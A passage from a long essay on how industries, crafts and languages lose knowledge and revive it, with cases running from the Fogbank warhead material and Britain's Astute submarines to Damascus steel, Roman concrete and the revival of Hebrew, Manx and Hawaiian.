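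In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort by the laboratories and factories did not solve them in time, and the agency completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the cost of the trouble at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills

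Less than a third of the overrun went on relearning the process. A larger share went on keeping a second group of workers in practice while they waited for the first. The overrun presumably excludes what NNSA had always planned to spend on the new factory.

NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. In answers to frequently asked questions, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had met the usual difficulties of building a complicated new plant, but conceded that retirements had made the work harder. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center notes that successful production dated from the spring of 2008. Elsewhere, it argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of technical expertise.

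GAO's account supports both explanations. NNSA had lost staff and records, so it needed time to relearn the process, and bad management then used up half of that time. GAO observed that the factory's delay matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. With better management, NNSA might have restored production on time, but it would still have had to relearn the process.

The records also seem to have omitted the role of an impurity. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, traced the trouble to one, judging by a remark in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which recommends the article. *How Humanity Forgot More Than It Ever Knew*, an essay on an internet forum, adds that the remade material failed at first because modern methods were too clean, and that nobody had ever documented what the old material contained by accident or why it mattered.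 The essay is a weak source for a classified process, but its version would explain why NNSA and GAO could disagree in good faith, since the agency may have had the recipe and still not have known how to make Fogbank.

If the story is right, the original workers never knew why their process worked, so the missing knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. The process went on working as long as nobody changed the conditions. Interviewing all of the workers before they retired would not have revealed the reason, although an unbroken production line would have kept the benefit without anyone understanding it. The people who restarted production had to find the cause, so they presumably understood Fogbank better than its first makers had.

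NNSA avoided a similar problem with the B61 bomb, for which it needed a material it no longer made. It tried to develop an alternative but could not manufacture one that met the requirements. Meanwhile, the military relaxed a requirement it no longer needed, and NNSA recovered enough of the original material from bombs it was dismantling. The refurbishment finished on schedule, but nobody had revived the production process, and the supply of old bombs is finite.

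The American weapons complex still has dormant processes to restart, which GAO listed in 2020 among the risks to another warhead, the W80-4. The laboratories have put more work into their archives. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of notebooks, procedures and drawings from Rocky Flats, a Colorado factory that made warhead parts from 1952 to 1989. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving and sharing knowledge, including changes in how it teaches people about weapons. Such archives will help most where the original makers knew what was worth recording.

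### The Astute submarines

A gap in production can damage an industry even if it never closes, as happened with Britain's Astute submarines. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, had built the four Vanguard nuclear-missile submarines. The government cut military spending after the Cold War, and work on the next class, the Astute, did not begin for a long time. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011, using earlier reports and interviews with managers and shipyard staff. It concluded that the skills needed to design and build submarines had atrophied during the gap, which made the Astute boats slower and more expensive to produce. The ministry had not allowed for the cost of rebuilding those skills.

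By late 2009 the first three boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee. Lost skills were not the only cause. The ministry had handed many of its former responsibilities to private companies that were not ready for them. It had also assumed, wrongly according to RAND, that three-dimensional design software would save labour. No one has worked out how much each cause contributed to the overrun. The causes were also linked, because a team that had recently designed a submarine would have been more likely to see that the software estimates were too optimistic.

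The ministry had also cut its own professional staff. RAND's advice that it should be an "intelligent customer" implies that it had partly ceased to be one. The customer's expertise is easy to overlook, but it is needed to judge whether a design is safe and whether a builder's promises are realistic. A ministry can lose that expertise even while the shipyard still has its skilled workers.

To get the programme moving, the British bought help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder whose staff had recently designed the Virginia class. This was partly resumption, because Barrow still had people who had built submarines, and partly reintroduction, because it relearned lost skills from Electric Boat. Britain could do this only because a close ally had kept building submarines and was willing to share its expertise.

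The American Virginia class submarines came soon after the Seawolf class, which the Navy had cut from a planned 29 boats to three. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) attributes much of Virginia's success to people in government and industry who were determined to do better than they had on Seawolf and still had first-hand experience. It thought Britain could benefit from Astute in the same way when it replaced the Vanguard boats, whereas Australia would be returning to submarine building after a gap of more than ten years. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a gap, since the countries differ in much else, including the size of their fleets, but it suggests that even a troubled project can preserve skills for the next one.

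RAND concludes that governments should estimate what a gap will cost before they accept it. *Sustaining Design and Production Resources*, an earlier study of the British submarine industry, considered when to order the remaining boats and how to bridge a gap in production at Barrow. Ordering submarines early to keep a workforce busy is also expensive, so it may sometimes be cheaper to let skills fade and pay to rebuild them. RAND's *Learning from Experience, Volume I* draws lessons from five programmes in the United States, Britain and Australia, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Britain.

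### Measured rates of organisational forgetting

Economists have tried to measure how fast a factory forgets. It has been known since the 1930s that the labour needed for each aircraft falls as a manufacturer builds more of them. The usual way of adding forgetting is to treat experience as a stock that leaks:

E(t) = δE(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E is the stock of experience, q is the number of units the factory made in the previous month, and δ (delta) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost. If δ is less than 1, experience can shrink when production slows, even though the cumulative total of aircraft keeps rising. Each new aircraft then takes more labour than the one before.

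Lockheed lost production know-how in the 1970s, when it cut production of its TriStar airliner. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard used the company's production data to estimate that its accumulated experience shrank by about 4% a month, which compounds to about 39% a year. He also found that experience with one version of the TriStar carried over only in part to another.

In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had reported much faster forgetting in the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated δ at about 0.75, which would leave a yard with only 3% of its experience after a year's stoppage. Peter Thompson re-examined the wartime yards in 2007 with better data and found forgetting of only a few per cent a month, close to Benkard's estimate for aircraft.

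If every doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by a fifth, a typical figure for aircraft, then at Benkard's rate a factory that stopped for a year would need about 17% more labour for its next unit. After five years it would have 9% of its experience left and would need about 2.2 times as much labour as when it stopped. At the rate in the 1990 study, a one-year stoppage would triple the labour. An estimate that high needs strong evidence, and Thompson's results make it difficult to accept.

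Even the lower rates are risky to apply to a long halt. Researchers estimated them from factories that were still working, where output rose and fell. Besides making people forget, a slowdown leads to layoffs, moves the remaining workers to unfamiliar jobs and disrupts suppliers, and in the data all of this can look like forgetting. Nobody knows whether the same percentage would still be lost each year after a factory had been closed for ten years. Experience in these studies is also a measure of efficiency, so a factory that had lost all of it would be about as slow as it was with its first aircraft, provided that it still had competent engineers and a sound design. The rates don't measure the kind of loss that NNSA met with Fogbank, where for a time the factory could not make an acceptable product at any price.

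NNSA and the Barrow yard both recovered, but they had large budgets, patient customers, and some people who still knew part of the work. The Soviet bomb is the closest case here to a revival from documents alone, since its makers had Fuchs's description and no contact with anyone who had built one. They succeeded in four years, with some of the best physicists in Europe and top priority from their government. Crafts whose last practitioner has died seldom have such support.

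## Crafts that died out and attempts to bring them back

Heritage Crafts, a British charity, publishes a Red List of crafts at risk, and the list includes crafts that have already died out. This makes it more useful than most collections of revival stories, which leave out the failures. A craft qualifies if it depends on manual skill and an understanding of traditional materials and techniques, and if at least two successive generations have practised it. For the 2025 edition the charity's researchers contacted more than 900 organisations and individuals to ask how many people still practised each craft, how many were learning it and what threatened it. They then sorted 285 crafts into four groups, partly by these numbers and partly by judgement, as IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025) explains:

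- 5 extinct in the United Kingdom
- 72 critically endangered
- 93 endangered
- 115 viable, meaning that there are enough makers to pass the skills on

Heritage Crafts' *Categories of risk* lists five crafts as extinct: hand-stitching cricket balls, beating gold into leaf, making lacrosse sticks, blowing sheet glass by mouth, and making the moulds and deckles used to form sheets of paper. The charity counts only crafts that ended in the past generation, and "extinct" refers only to Britain. The MERL's *Heritage Crafts at Risk* notes that cricket balls marked "Made in England" come from India and Pakistan and are only finished in England. A British beginner could presumably still learn to stitch them in India or Pakistan.

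A sixth craft, making sieves and riddles (coarse sieves for soil or grain), was listed as extinct in 2017. It came off the list two years later because two new makers had taken it up and were starting to sell their work, according to NSEAD's *craft skills*. The glassblower Elliot Walker is now trying to revive mouth-blown flat glass with a grant from the charity. Of six crafts declared extinct on the Red List, one has returned and another may. Six cases are too few to give a success rate, and all six had lapsed only recently.

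The list covered 169 crafts in 2017, of which 17 were critically endangered. The number of critically endangered crafts has since more than quadrupled, but much of the increase comes from a wider search. In 2019, for example, 16 of the 36 critically endangered crafts were new entries (Heritage Crafts Association, *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts*, 2019). Changes to crafts already on the list are better evidence of how they are faring. Between 2023 and 2025, glove making, rake making and besom broom making all became critically endangered, while hazel basket making improved enough for the association to call it "resurgent".

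A count of crafts can miss a decline in the number of people practising them, because a craft can stay on an official list until its last workshop closes. Under a 1974 law, Japan's government designates traditional crafts whose techniques go back about a century or more. Its list has grown to more than 240, but the number of people working in these crafts fell from about 290,000 in 1979 to a little over 60,000 in 2016.

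### Why crafts die

Most crafts on the Red List are in trouble because their makers can no longer earn a living from them. BBC News' *Heritage Crafts* attributes the end of British gold beating to cheaper imports, mostly from China. Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* cites rising costs, market pressures and a lack of structured training as causes. These problems make one another worse, since a maker who barely earns the minimum wage can't pay a trainee, and few young people will spend years learning a trade with such poor prospects. Some crafts are left with one or two makers, far below any threshold Henrich's model would suggest, and end when those makers die or retire. Britain's last mould and deckle maker, Ron MacDonald, died in 2017.

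Crafts also depend on one another. Hand papermakers need moulds, so they lost a domestic supplier when MacDonald died. Silversmiths rely on specialists who cast, polish and draw wire, and these trades went onto the endangered list in 2025 because firms in Birmingham and Sheffield could not recruit. Without these specialists, a fully skilled silversmith might be unable to finish a commission. Anyone reviving a craft after a long gap may first have to revive the trades that made its tools and materials.

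### Kayaks and bows among the Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland lost several crafts that they still needed. By the middle of the nineteenth century they had no kayaks, bows or leisters, which are three-pronged fishing spears. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) attributes the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make them. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so no examples were left to copy. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou and caught few fish, although the streams were full of char. The Polar Inuit remembered the missing tools but could not recreate them. About 1862 a party of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, and the Polar Inuit immediately adopted the newcomers' tools.

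The burials probably mattered a good deal. Elsewhere, people have been able to work from surviving objects. The Museums Association's *Hanging by a thread* (2026) describes how the return of ancestral objects is helping communities renew skills that colonial rule disrupted.

The date of the loss is uncertain. LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, say that kayaks and bows had disappeared before Europeans first met the Inughuit in 1818. If so, an epidemic in the 1820s cannot have caused the loss, although an earlier one might have. The gap would also have been longer than the 40 years that Boyd and his co-authors give, though perhaps not much longer. Radiocarbon dates for a kayak found in the region in 1921 were surprisingly recent, and *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) concludes that local people used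 kayaks until shortly before the colonial period.

A shortage of wood could also explain some of the loss. *Of Skin and Bones* (Vitale and Grønnow 2024) describes a dog sled that the explorer John Ross acquired from the Inughuit in 1818. Its makers had lashed it together from 89 pieces, nearly all bone, antler or ivory, and the researchers infer that the Inughuit had been cut off from the trade that once brought them wood. A kayak frame normally takes a lot of wood. By the 1860s whalers and wrecked ships were supplying it, so the Baffin Islanders arrived just as kayaks became easier to build. This weakens the case for treating the kayak as purely a loss of knowledge. But Boyd and his co-authors also report that Inughuit snow houses lacked the long entrance passages that kept other Inuit warm, and a shortage of wood can't explain that, because the passages were built of snow.

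The shape of the later kayaks suggests that the Inughuit did learn from the migrants. Around 1900 they were building large, broad kayaks like those of Baffin Island, unlike the small, sleek ones of West Greenland. Over the next half-century the design moved back towards the West Greenland type, so the Inughuit had working kayaks again several decades before they returned to the regional style.

This reintroduction took much more than a visit. According to Mary-Rousselière's *Merqusâq*, more than 40 people set out from Baffin Island and travelled for years, but most turned back before the rest reached Greenland. Those who arrived lived among the Inughuit for several years, and some settled for good. A century later, about 38% of the population could trace some ancestry to them, according to *Living on the Edge* (LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent, 2016). Ross had brought an interpreter from West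 Greenland in 1818, but his party and the Inughuit met only four times in five days, and kayaks did not return.

### Roman concrete

In the first century BC, the Roman architect Vitruvius described how to make concrete with lime and volcanic ash. Copies of his book survived the Middle Ages, as did the Pantheon in Rome, whose concrete dome is 43 metres across. Even so, builders in western Europe largely gave up concrete on this scale after the western empire collapsed. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton used Italian volcanic ash in the mortar of the Eddystone lighthouse, off the south-west coast of England. Portland cement, patented in 1824, later gave builders a substitute for most uses of Roman concrete, well over a thousand years after the collapse and while much of the Roman method was still unknown.

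Interest in the method persisted because some Roman concrete has lasted so well. It contains small white lumps of lime. Linda Seymour and colleagues studied samples from the city wall of Privernum, south-east of Rome, and concluded in *Hot mixing* (2023) that the builders had used quicklime, which comes straight from the kiln and gives off great heat when it meets water. Mixing it in hot leaves brittle lumps, which many researchers had put down to careless mixing. When a crack runs through a lump and lets in water, the water dissolves some of the lime, which then recrystallizes and fills the crack. To test this, the team made concrete with quicklime, cracked it and ran water through the cracks. The flow stopped within two weeks, whereas a sample made without quicklime went on leaking.

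People usually read Vitruvius as saying to slake the lime with water before mixing, so anyone who followed that instruction would have made a different material. In 2025 some of the same researchers reported further evidence from a house that was under construction when Vesuvius buried Pompeii in AD 79. Workmen there had left heaps of quicklime already mixed dry with volcanic ash. This is about as direct as evidence of a dead craft's method can be, but it comes from a single building site, and other Roman builders may have worked differently.

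It is less certain that hot mixing made the buildings last. Marie Jackson and colleagues (2017) attribute the strength of Roman harbour works partly to minerals that formed as sea water seeped through the concrete. Roman structures also contain no steel reinforcement, which often rusts and cracks modern concrete. And people see only the Roman buildings that are still standing. Researchers can show in a laboratory that a crack seals in two weeks, but they cannot test the concrete over two thousand years.

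### Damascus steel

Swordsmiths may have lost the ability to make Damascus steel because their raw material changed, even though their methods stayed the same. They worked mostly in the Middle East and India, forging blades from small ingots of wootz, a high-carbon steel that came mainly from India. The finished blades had a pattern like watered silk. The best work seems to have ended during the eighteenth century, though people in Sri Lanka could still demonstrate a related way of making steel in the early twentieth. Many blades and some travellers' descriptions of the work survived, but no instructions that a later smith could simply follow to make another.

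John Verhoeven, an American metallurgist, and Alfred Pendray, a bladesmith, produced the best-known reconstruction of Damascus steel. They melted iron in sealed crucibles with charcoal, glass and leaves, then forged the ingots through many cycles of heating and cooling. With William Dauksch, they explained the steel's surface pattern in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (1998). The wootz steel had to contain elements such as vanadium, at roughly hundredths of one per cent or less. During repeated heating and forging, these impurities caused particles of hard iron carbide to line up in bands, which acid etching makes visible.

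Only some Indian ores would have contained the right impurities. Verhoeven and his co-authors therefore suggest that the ingots began to come from other ores, and that smiths who followed their usual routine no longer got the pattern. They could not have known why, and after a generation without success nobody would have been left to teach the technique. If the story of the Fogbank impurity is true, its original makers also didn't know what their process depended on.

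This account of the decline is a hypothesis, and falling demand may explain as much of it. Guns had made swords less important, and cheap European steel was competing with Indian ingots. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a reconstruction. The Stanford metallurgists Oleg Sherby and Jeffrey Wadsworth had earlier announced that they could make Damascus steel by a different forging method, but Verhoeven denied that their steel had the structure of the old blades. Marianne Reibold and colleagues (2006) then reported carbon nanotubes in a seventeenth-century sabre, but it is unclear whether these affected the blade.

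Pendray's blades resemble the museum pieces in composition, surface pattern and microscopic structure. This is a much stricter test of the product than most revived crafts face, but a weaker test of the method, because different sequences of heating and hammering might produce the same bands. It also leaves out the smith's own standards. A Persian master may have rejected blades that a modern laboratory would pass, perhaps for how they bent or how the pattern ran.

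### Stradivari's violins

It is doubtful that violin makers after Stradivari lost anything a player or listener could detect. Performers who doubt modern makers usually know which violin they are hearing and may know what it is worth. The acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz and her colleagues withheld that information in three experiments.

| Published | Participants | Violins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
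| 2012 | 21 experienced violinists, in a hotel room | 3 new, 3 old (two by Stradivari, one by Guarneri) | 13 chose a new violin to take home; a Stradivari was the least popular |
| 2014 | 10 well-known soloists, in a rehearsal room and a concert hall | 6 new, 6 old (five by Stradivari) | 6 chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour |
| 2017 | 55 listeners near Paris and 82 in New York | 3 new, 3 by Stradivari | Listeners generally preferred the new violins and thought they carried better |

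In the first experiment, the players wore dark goggles, and a dab of perfume on each chin rest hid the smell of old wood. Neither the soloists nor the listeners could tell old violins from new ones any better than by guessing. This finding is the most damaging to the legend, because a unique sound should be recognizable even to people with different preferences.

Each trial used only a handful of violins, and the organisers had selected good new ones, so an ordinary modern violin might have done worse. Owners of old violins do not usually let strangers adjust them. Some players also say that it takes months or years to learn what a Stradivari can do, and the sessions lasted only an hour or so. Joseph Curtin, a member of the team, makes violins himself, but he could not have influenced players who did not know which instrument they were holding. None of these objections explains why the old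 violins were so hard to pick out.

Even if modern makers have matched the sound, they may not have recovered the craft. Hwan-Ching Tai and colleagues (2017) analysed maple from Stradivari's instruments and found signs of a mineral treatment that later makers did not use. So part of the practice probably lapsed, and makers have reached a similar result without it. People have also altered nearly all the old violins, for example by fitting longer necks and stronger bass bars, and the wood has aged for three centuries. Makers therefore cannot compare a new violin with the sound the old ones had when they left the workshop.

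### The roof of Notre-Dame

The fire of April 2019 destroyed the medieval oak frame over the nave and choir of Notre-Dame in Paris. Some people said a copy was impossible because France no longer had large enough oaks, or because the timber would have to dry for years. Frédéric Épaud, an archaeologist who studies medieval carpentry, replied that they misunderstood how the original carpenters had worked. The carpenters had felled about a thousand trees, nearly all of them slender, and had cut and assembled the wood while it was still green.

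Carpenters already knew from experience that the medieval roof frame of Notre-Dame in Paris, which burned in 2019, could be rebuilt by hand. At Guédelon, in Burgundy, builders have been putting up a castle with thirteenth-century methods since 1997. Its carpenters use axes to square each beam from a single green log, following the grain so that the long fibres stay intact, whereas a sawmill would cut across them. In 2020 the volunteers of Charpentiers sans frontières ("carpenters without borders") used hand tools to build a full-size copy of one of Notre-Dame's lost trusses and raised it in front of the cathedral. The architects Rémi Fromont and Cédric Trentesaux had measured the old frame a few years before the fire, so its dimensions were known. The team that rebuilt it included people who had worked at Guédelon, and a toolmaker in Alsace forged dozens of axes for them. The cathedral reopened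 in December 2024.

This revived a craft that had only partly been lost. French carpenters never stopped building timber frames, and they still teach the traditional geometry for marking out joints. But they had mostly stopped squaring timber by hand for whole roofs, which sawmills had made uneconomic by the early twentieth century. Cathedral roofs also gave them little regular practice, since one can last 800 years, whereas carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan rebuild it every 20 years. Guédelon, a castle that nobody urgently needed, gave its carpenters two decades to practise and make mistakes before they were called on to help rebuild a cathedral roof.

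Here the revivers could check more of the method than a swordsmith or violin maker can, because an axe leaves marks that show how the carpenter stood and struck, and other medieval roofs still have such marks for comparison. Cranes lifted the new trusses into place, so the project did not test the medieval way of raising them. The medieval carpenters also decided for themselves how crooked a beam could be and still belong in a good roof, while the modern team took most of those decisions from a survey.

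## Languages that lost their speakers, and those brought back

One smith can revive a way of making steel, but a language needs people who speak it to one another, and it lasts only if some of them speak it to their children. Linguists have kept much better track of languages than anyone has of crafts, so they can estimate how many languages will soon lapse and compare revivals that started from very different materials.

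### How a language lapses

Some languages have lapsed because an epidemic or a massacre killed their speakers. More often, speakers switch to another language, sometimes because a government forces them to. *Assessing Endangerment* (Lewis and Simons, 2010) describes how a language usually falls out of use in some settings before it loses its speakers. People stop expecting to hear it at work, in school or in government offices, and parents then decide that another language will do more for their children. The remaining speakers then have fewer people to talk to as they grow old and die.

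The last native speakers of a language die about a lifetime after parents stop passing it on. Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, was born in 1877, when most parents on the island were already bringing up their children in English. He died in 1974. For most of that time, anyone who wanted to learn Manx could still have learned it from a native speaker.

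Lewis and Simons, who worked on Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, devised the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS) to track this decline. It has 13 levels and extends an eight-level scale that the linguist Joshua Fishman published in 1991. The top levels describe languages with international, national or regional roles, or with an established place in schools and writing. The lower levels depend on which generations still speak the language.

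| Level | Label | Who still speaks the language |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations, and children learn it as their first language |
| 6b | Threatened | All generations, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents use it among themselves but not with their children |
| 8a | Moribund | Only the grandparents' generation speaks it actively |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | Only grandparents or older people, who seldom have a chance to use it |
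| 9 | Dormant | Nobody knows more than a few symbolic words, but a community identifies with it |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody, and no community identifies with it |

The language catalogue Ethnologue separated dormant from extinct languages after many people wrote to object that it had called their own language extinct. The distinction is also useful in practice because a dormant language has people with a reason to revive it.

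The scale does not depend on the number of speakers. Some languages of Papua New Guinea, such as Neko and Mato, have only a few hundred speakers in one or a few villages but are not endangered. Domari, an Indo-European language with over a quarter of a million speakers, is endangered because too few children are learning it. In Henrich's model, by contrast, a few hundred people may be too few to maintain a difficult craft. Languages probably differ because children who hear a language all day normally learn it fully, so very little is lost in copying.

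### How many languages may lapse this century

The figures for Neko, Mato and Domari come from *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021), in which Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues analysed 6,511 languages, more than 90% of the world's spoken languages. They found 37% at level 6b or worse, and 13% of those had no native speakers left. They tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, including climate, income, roads and education policy, and checked their model against data they had not used to fit it. They also adjusted for the fate that related or neighbouring languages often share, so that a single regional history would not count as dozens of independent cases.

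The number of native speakers was the best predictor of endangerment. Languages were also more endangered where there were more roads, more years of schooling, and other endangered languages nearby. Languages that bordered on many others were safer on average, and islands and rough terrain gave no clear protection, so contact with neighbours did not seem to be the problem. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads matter because they connect remote villages to towns, where people need the language of commerce and government. Schooling predicted endangerment much better than national income did, which fits the complaint that schools teach children in the dominant language at the expense of their own.

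These are correlations, and the best model explained only 34% of the variation in endangerment. The schooling figures are national averages, although Bromham and colleagues cite a study of one Indigenous community in northern Australia that found the same pattern among individuals. Their data also leave out much of the history. Australia and the United States, for instance, now average many years of schooling, but their governments took Indigenous children from their parents and punished them for speaking their languages. Some of the apparent effect of schooling may come from that earlier violence, even though the model allowed for differences between regions. Laws providing for teaching in minority languages were not associated with less endangerment, perhaps because many are barely implemented.

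For each language that children are no longer reliably learning, Bromham and colleagues estimated how many speakers would still be alive in later decades. They used the current number of speakers, the EGIDS level, which indicates roughly how old those speakers are, and the age structure of the population. They forecast that language loss could triple within 40 years, with at least one language lapsing every month, and that more than 1,500 languages could lose their last native speakers by 2100. The forecast does not depend on roads or schools, and adding projected changes in climate and land use hardly altered it.

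The calculation assumes nobody intervenes, so it will be too high if revivals succeed. It also assumes every language now passing safely to children will continue to do so, which probably makes it too low. The speaker counts vary in quality, and those for Australia are especially patchy. But the basic reasoning is hard to fault, because a language that only people over 60 speak will have no native speakers in 50 years unless somebody teaches it to a child.

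Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) counts 3,193 endangered languages out of 7,159, or 44%, and cites Ethnologue's totals of 337 dormant and 454 extinct languages. This share is higher than the 2021 figure, but the two counts cover different sets of languages, so the difference need not mean that matters have worsened. According to Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago*, roughly four languages now disappear each year. The forecast of 1,500 losses by 2100 averages about 19 a year, so most of the predicted losses are still to come.

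Languages were disappearing on a large scale long before modern schools and roads. The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) describes a study by Damian Blasi and colleagues, who estimated how many languages existed in the past from the size of forager groups and reconstructions of world population. Their models put the peak between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, with tens of thousands of languages, and FBC News' *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* (2026) gives a range from 30,000 to more than 75,000. These rough estimates rest on assumptions about how many people shared a language. If they are even approximately right, most languages of that period vanished and left nothing from which a later generation could revive them.

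The same could still happen to many living languages. About a third of the 1,500 in Bromham and colleagues' forecast have little or no documentation. Most of them still have speakers whom linguists could record.

### Five revivals

Revivers have worked with everything from living grandparents to a missionary's dictionary.

| Language | Time without native speakers | What the revivers had | Speakers now |
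|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | About 1,700 years | A huge literature that people had never stopped reading and adding to | Millions, most of them native |
| Manx | About a generation | Recordings, a Bible, and learners who had known the last speakers | More than 2,200 with some ability |
| Myaamia | About 30 years | Mission dictionaries and linguists' notes | Hundreds of learners, few of them fluent |
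| Wampanoag | Over a century | A Bible, letters and land deeds | A small number of learners and children |
| Hawaiian | None | Elders, recordings and a century of newspapers | About 18,600 at home in a 2016 state report |

Hebrew speakers had given up the language by about the end of the second century AD, mostly for Aramaic. For the next 1,700 years Jews prayed, studied, corresponded and wrote poetry in Hebrew, but no child learned it as a mother tongue. In Palestine, Jews from different countries sometimes used it as a common language (Doron 2016, *Introduction*). Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a Yiddish speaker from the Russian empire, settled in Palestine in 1881 and brought up his son entirely in Hebrew.

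One family could not have revived Hebrew without schools. According to Zuckermann's *Hybridity versus Revivability* (2009), the first children with two Hebrew-speaking parents were born to couples who had attended the earliest Hebrew schools and married in the first decade of the twentieth century. Teachers opened a Hebrew kindergarten in 1898. In 1914, after a year-long dispute, the trustees of a new technical institute in Haifa gave up their plan to teach in German. Eventually a child could be taught entirely in Hebrew from kindergarten to university. The British administration made Hebrew an official language in 1922.

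A census of 1916–18 shows how quickly children took up Hebrew. Among Ashkenazi Jews, whose families came mostly from central and eastern Europe, 61.9% of children spoke it but only 28.5% of adults did. The pattern is reversed in a dying language, which the old know better than the young. Among Sephardi Jews, many of whose families had lived in Palestine for generations, only 18.3% of children spoke Hebrew. Zuckermann counted more than five million Israeli Jews in 2009, most of them native speakers, and their number has since passed seven million.

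Revivers of Manx had the advantage of starting before the last native speakers died. Enthusiasts began organising classes in the late nineteenth century and later visited the remaining native speakers to learn from them and record them, according to Isle of Man Today's *A snapshot of Manx*. The Irish Folklore Commission also sent a team to make recordings in 1948. When Maddrell died, some people had already learned to speak Manx by talking with him and his contemporaries. State schools introduced lessons in 1992, and the Bunscoill Ghaelgagh, a primary school that teaches entirely in Manx, opened in 2001.

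According to JOMEC (2019), Phil Gawne, who helped found the Manx-language school on the Isle of Man, was one of the few parents on the island raising children in Manx at the time. Most pupils are fluent in Manx when they leave the school. The Endangered Languages Project says it has about seventy pupils, most from English-speaking homes. After UNESCO listed Manx as extinct in 2009, pupils wrote to ask what language they were writing in, and UNESCO changed the entry.

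Manx Radio's *'Upsurge' in people speaking Manx on the Island* reports that more than 2,200 people can understand and speak Manx. It also says that 20% of islanders understand the language, but 2,200 is under 3% of a population of about 84,000, so the 20% figure is either a mistake or includes people who know only a few words. The government wants 5,000 speakers by 2032, according to Isle of Man Today's *Thankful for the language*.

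The Myaamia, or Miami, people lived around what is now Indiana until the American government removed many of them to Kansas and later Oklahoma. The last fluent speakers of their language died around the 1960s. French missionaries had compiled dictionaries of it around 1700, and linguists had taken notes from speakers two centuries later. In the late 1980s David Costa, then a graduate student, began working out the grammar from these records. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe, learned the language from such records and used it at home with his four children. A research centre at Miami University in Ohio now produces teaching materials and trains teachers for the tribe.

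The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had gone much longer without speakers of their language, but they had unusually good records. The missionary John Eliot published a complete Bible in the language in 1663, and Wampanoag people left letters, wills and land deeds written in it. Jessie Little Doe Baird began the revival in 1993, studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and filled gaps in the vocabulary by comparing related languages that were still spoken. She brought up her daughter as the first native speaker in more than a century. In 2016 the project opened a preschool that teaches in Wampanoag, which gave other children somewhere to use it together.

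Hawaiian came close to losing its last speakers. After an 1896 law required schools to teach in English, most parents stopped passing the language on. By the early 1980s fewer than 50 children could speak it, apart from those on Niʻihau, a privately owned island where families had never given it up. Teachers and parents copied a method from New Zealand, where Māori grandparents were running nurseries in their own language. The first such Hawaiian nursery opened in 1984, although the law still restricted teaching in Hawaiian. The parents got the law changed in 1986, and the state began immersion classes the next year. WPR Newsletter's *Where Languages Go to Die* counts more than 20 immersion programmes today.

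Hawaiian is therefore a case of resumption, and Manx is very nearly one. The Myaamia and Wampanoag had to reconstruct their languages. Hebrew fits neither term well, because people kept using it in writing throughout the period when it had no native speakers.

### Irish, Welsh and Cornish

The Irish state has spent a century trying to make Irish the everyday language of the country again. After independence in 1922 it made the language compulsory in schools, and for decades it required Irish for many government jobs. In the 2022 census about 1.87 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside the education system. Compulsory lessons gave much of the population some knowledge of the language, but did not lead many families to use it at home. Irish might have fared even worse without the policy, but the lessons did not restore it to most of the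 places that had lost it.

It is harder to say whether Welsh is recovering. Census counts of Welsh speakers fell from 582,400 in 2001 to 538,300 in 2021, according to the Welsh Government's *Welsh language data from the Annual Population Survey* (2026). But the survey, which samples households, produced estimates that rose from 731,000 for March 2010 to 843,700 for the year to March 2026, or from 25.2% to 27.3% of people aged three or older.

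Both sources rely on people to judge whether they or their relatives can speak Welsh. The Welsh government wants a million speakers by 2050. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Our time to act* uses the census figure and warns that the plan assumes 680,000 speakers by the end of the next parliamentary term. Counts of Manx and Hawaiian speakers also depend on self-reports, so the same caution applies to them.

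Cornish had lost its native speakers by about 1800, and enthusiasts have been reviving it from medieval plays and other texts since 1904. They spent decades disagreeing about which period of the language to imitate and how to spell it, and adopted a common written standard only in 2008. Fewer than 600 people named it as their main language in the 2021 census.

### Whether the old language came back

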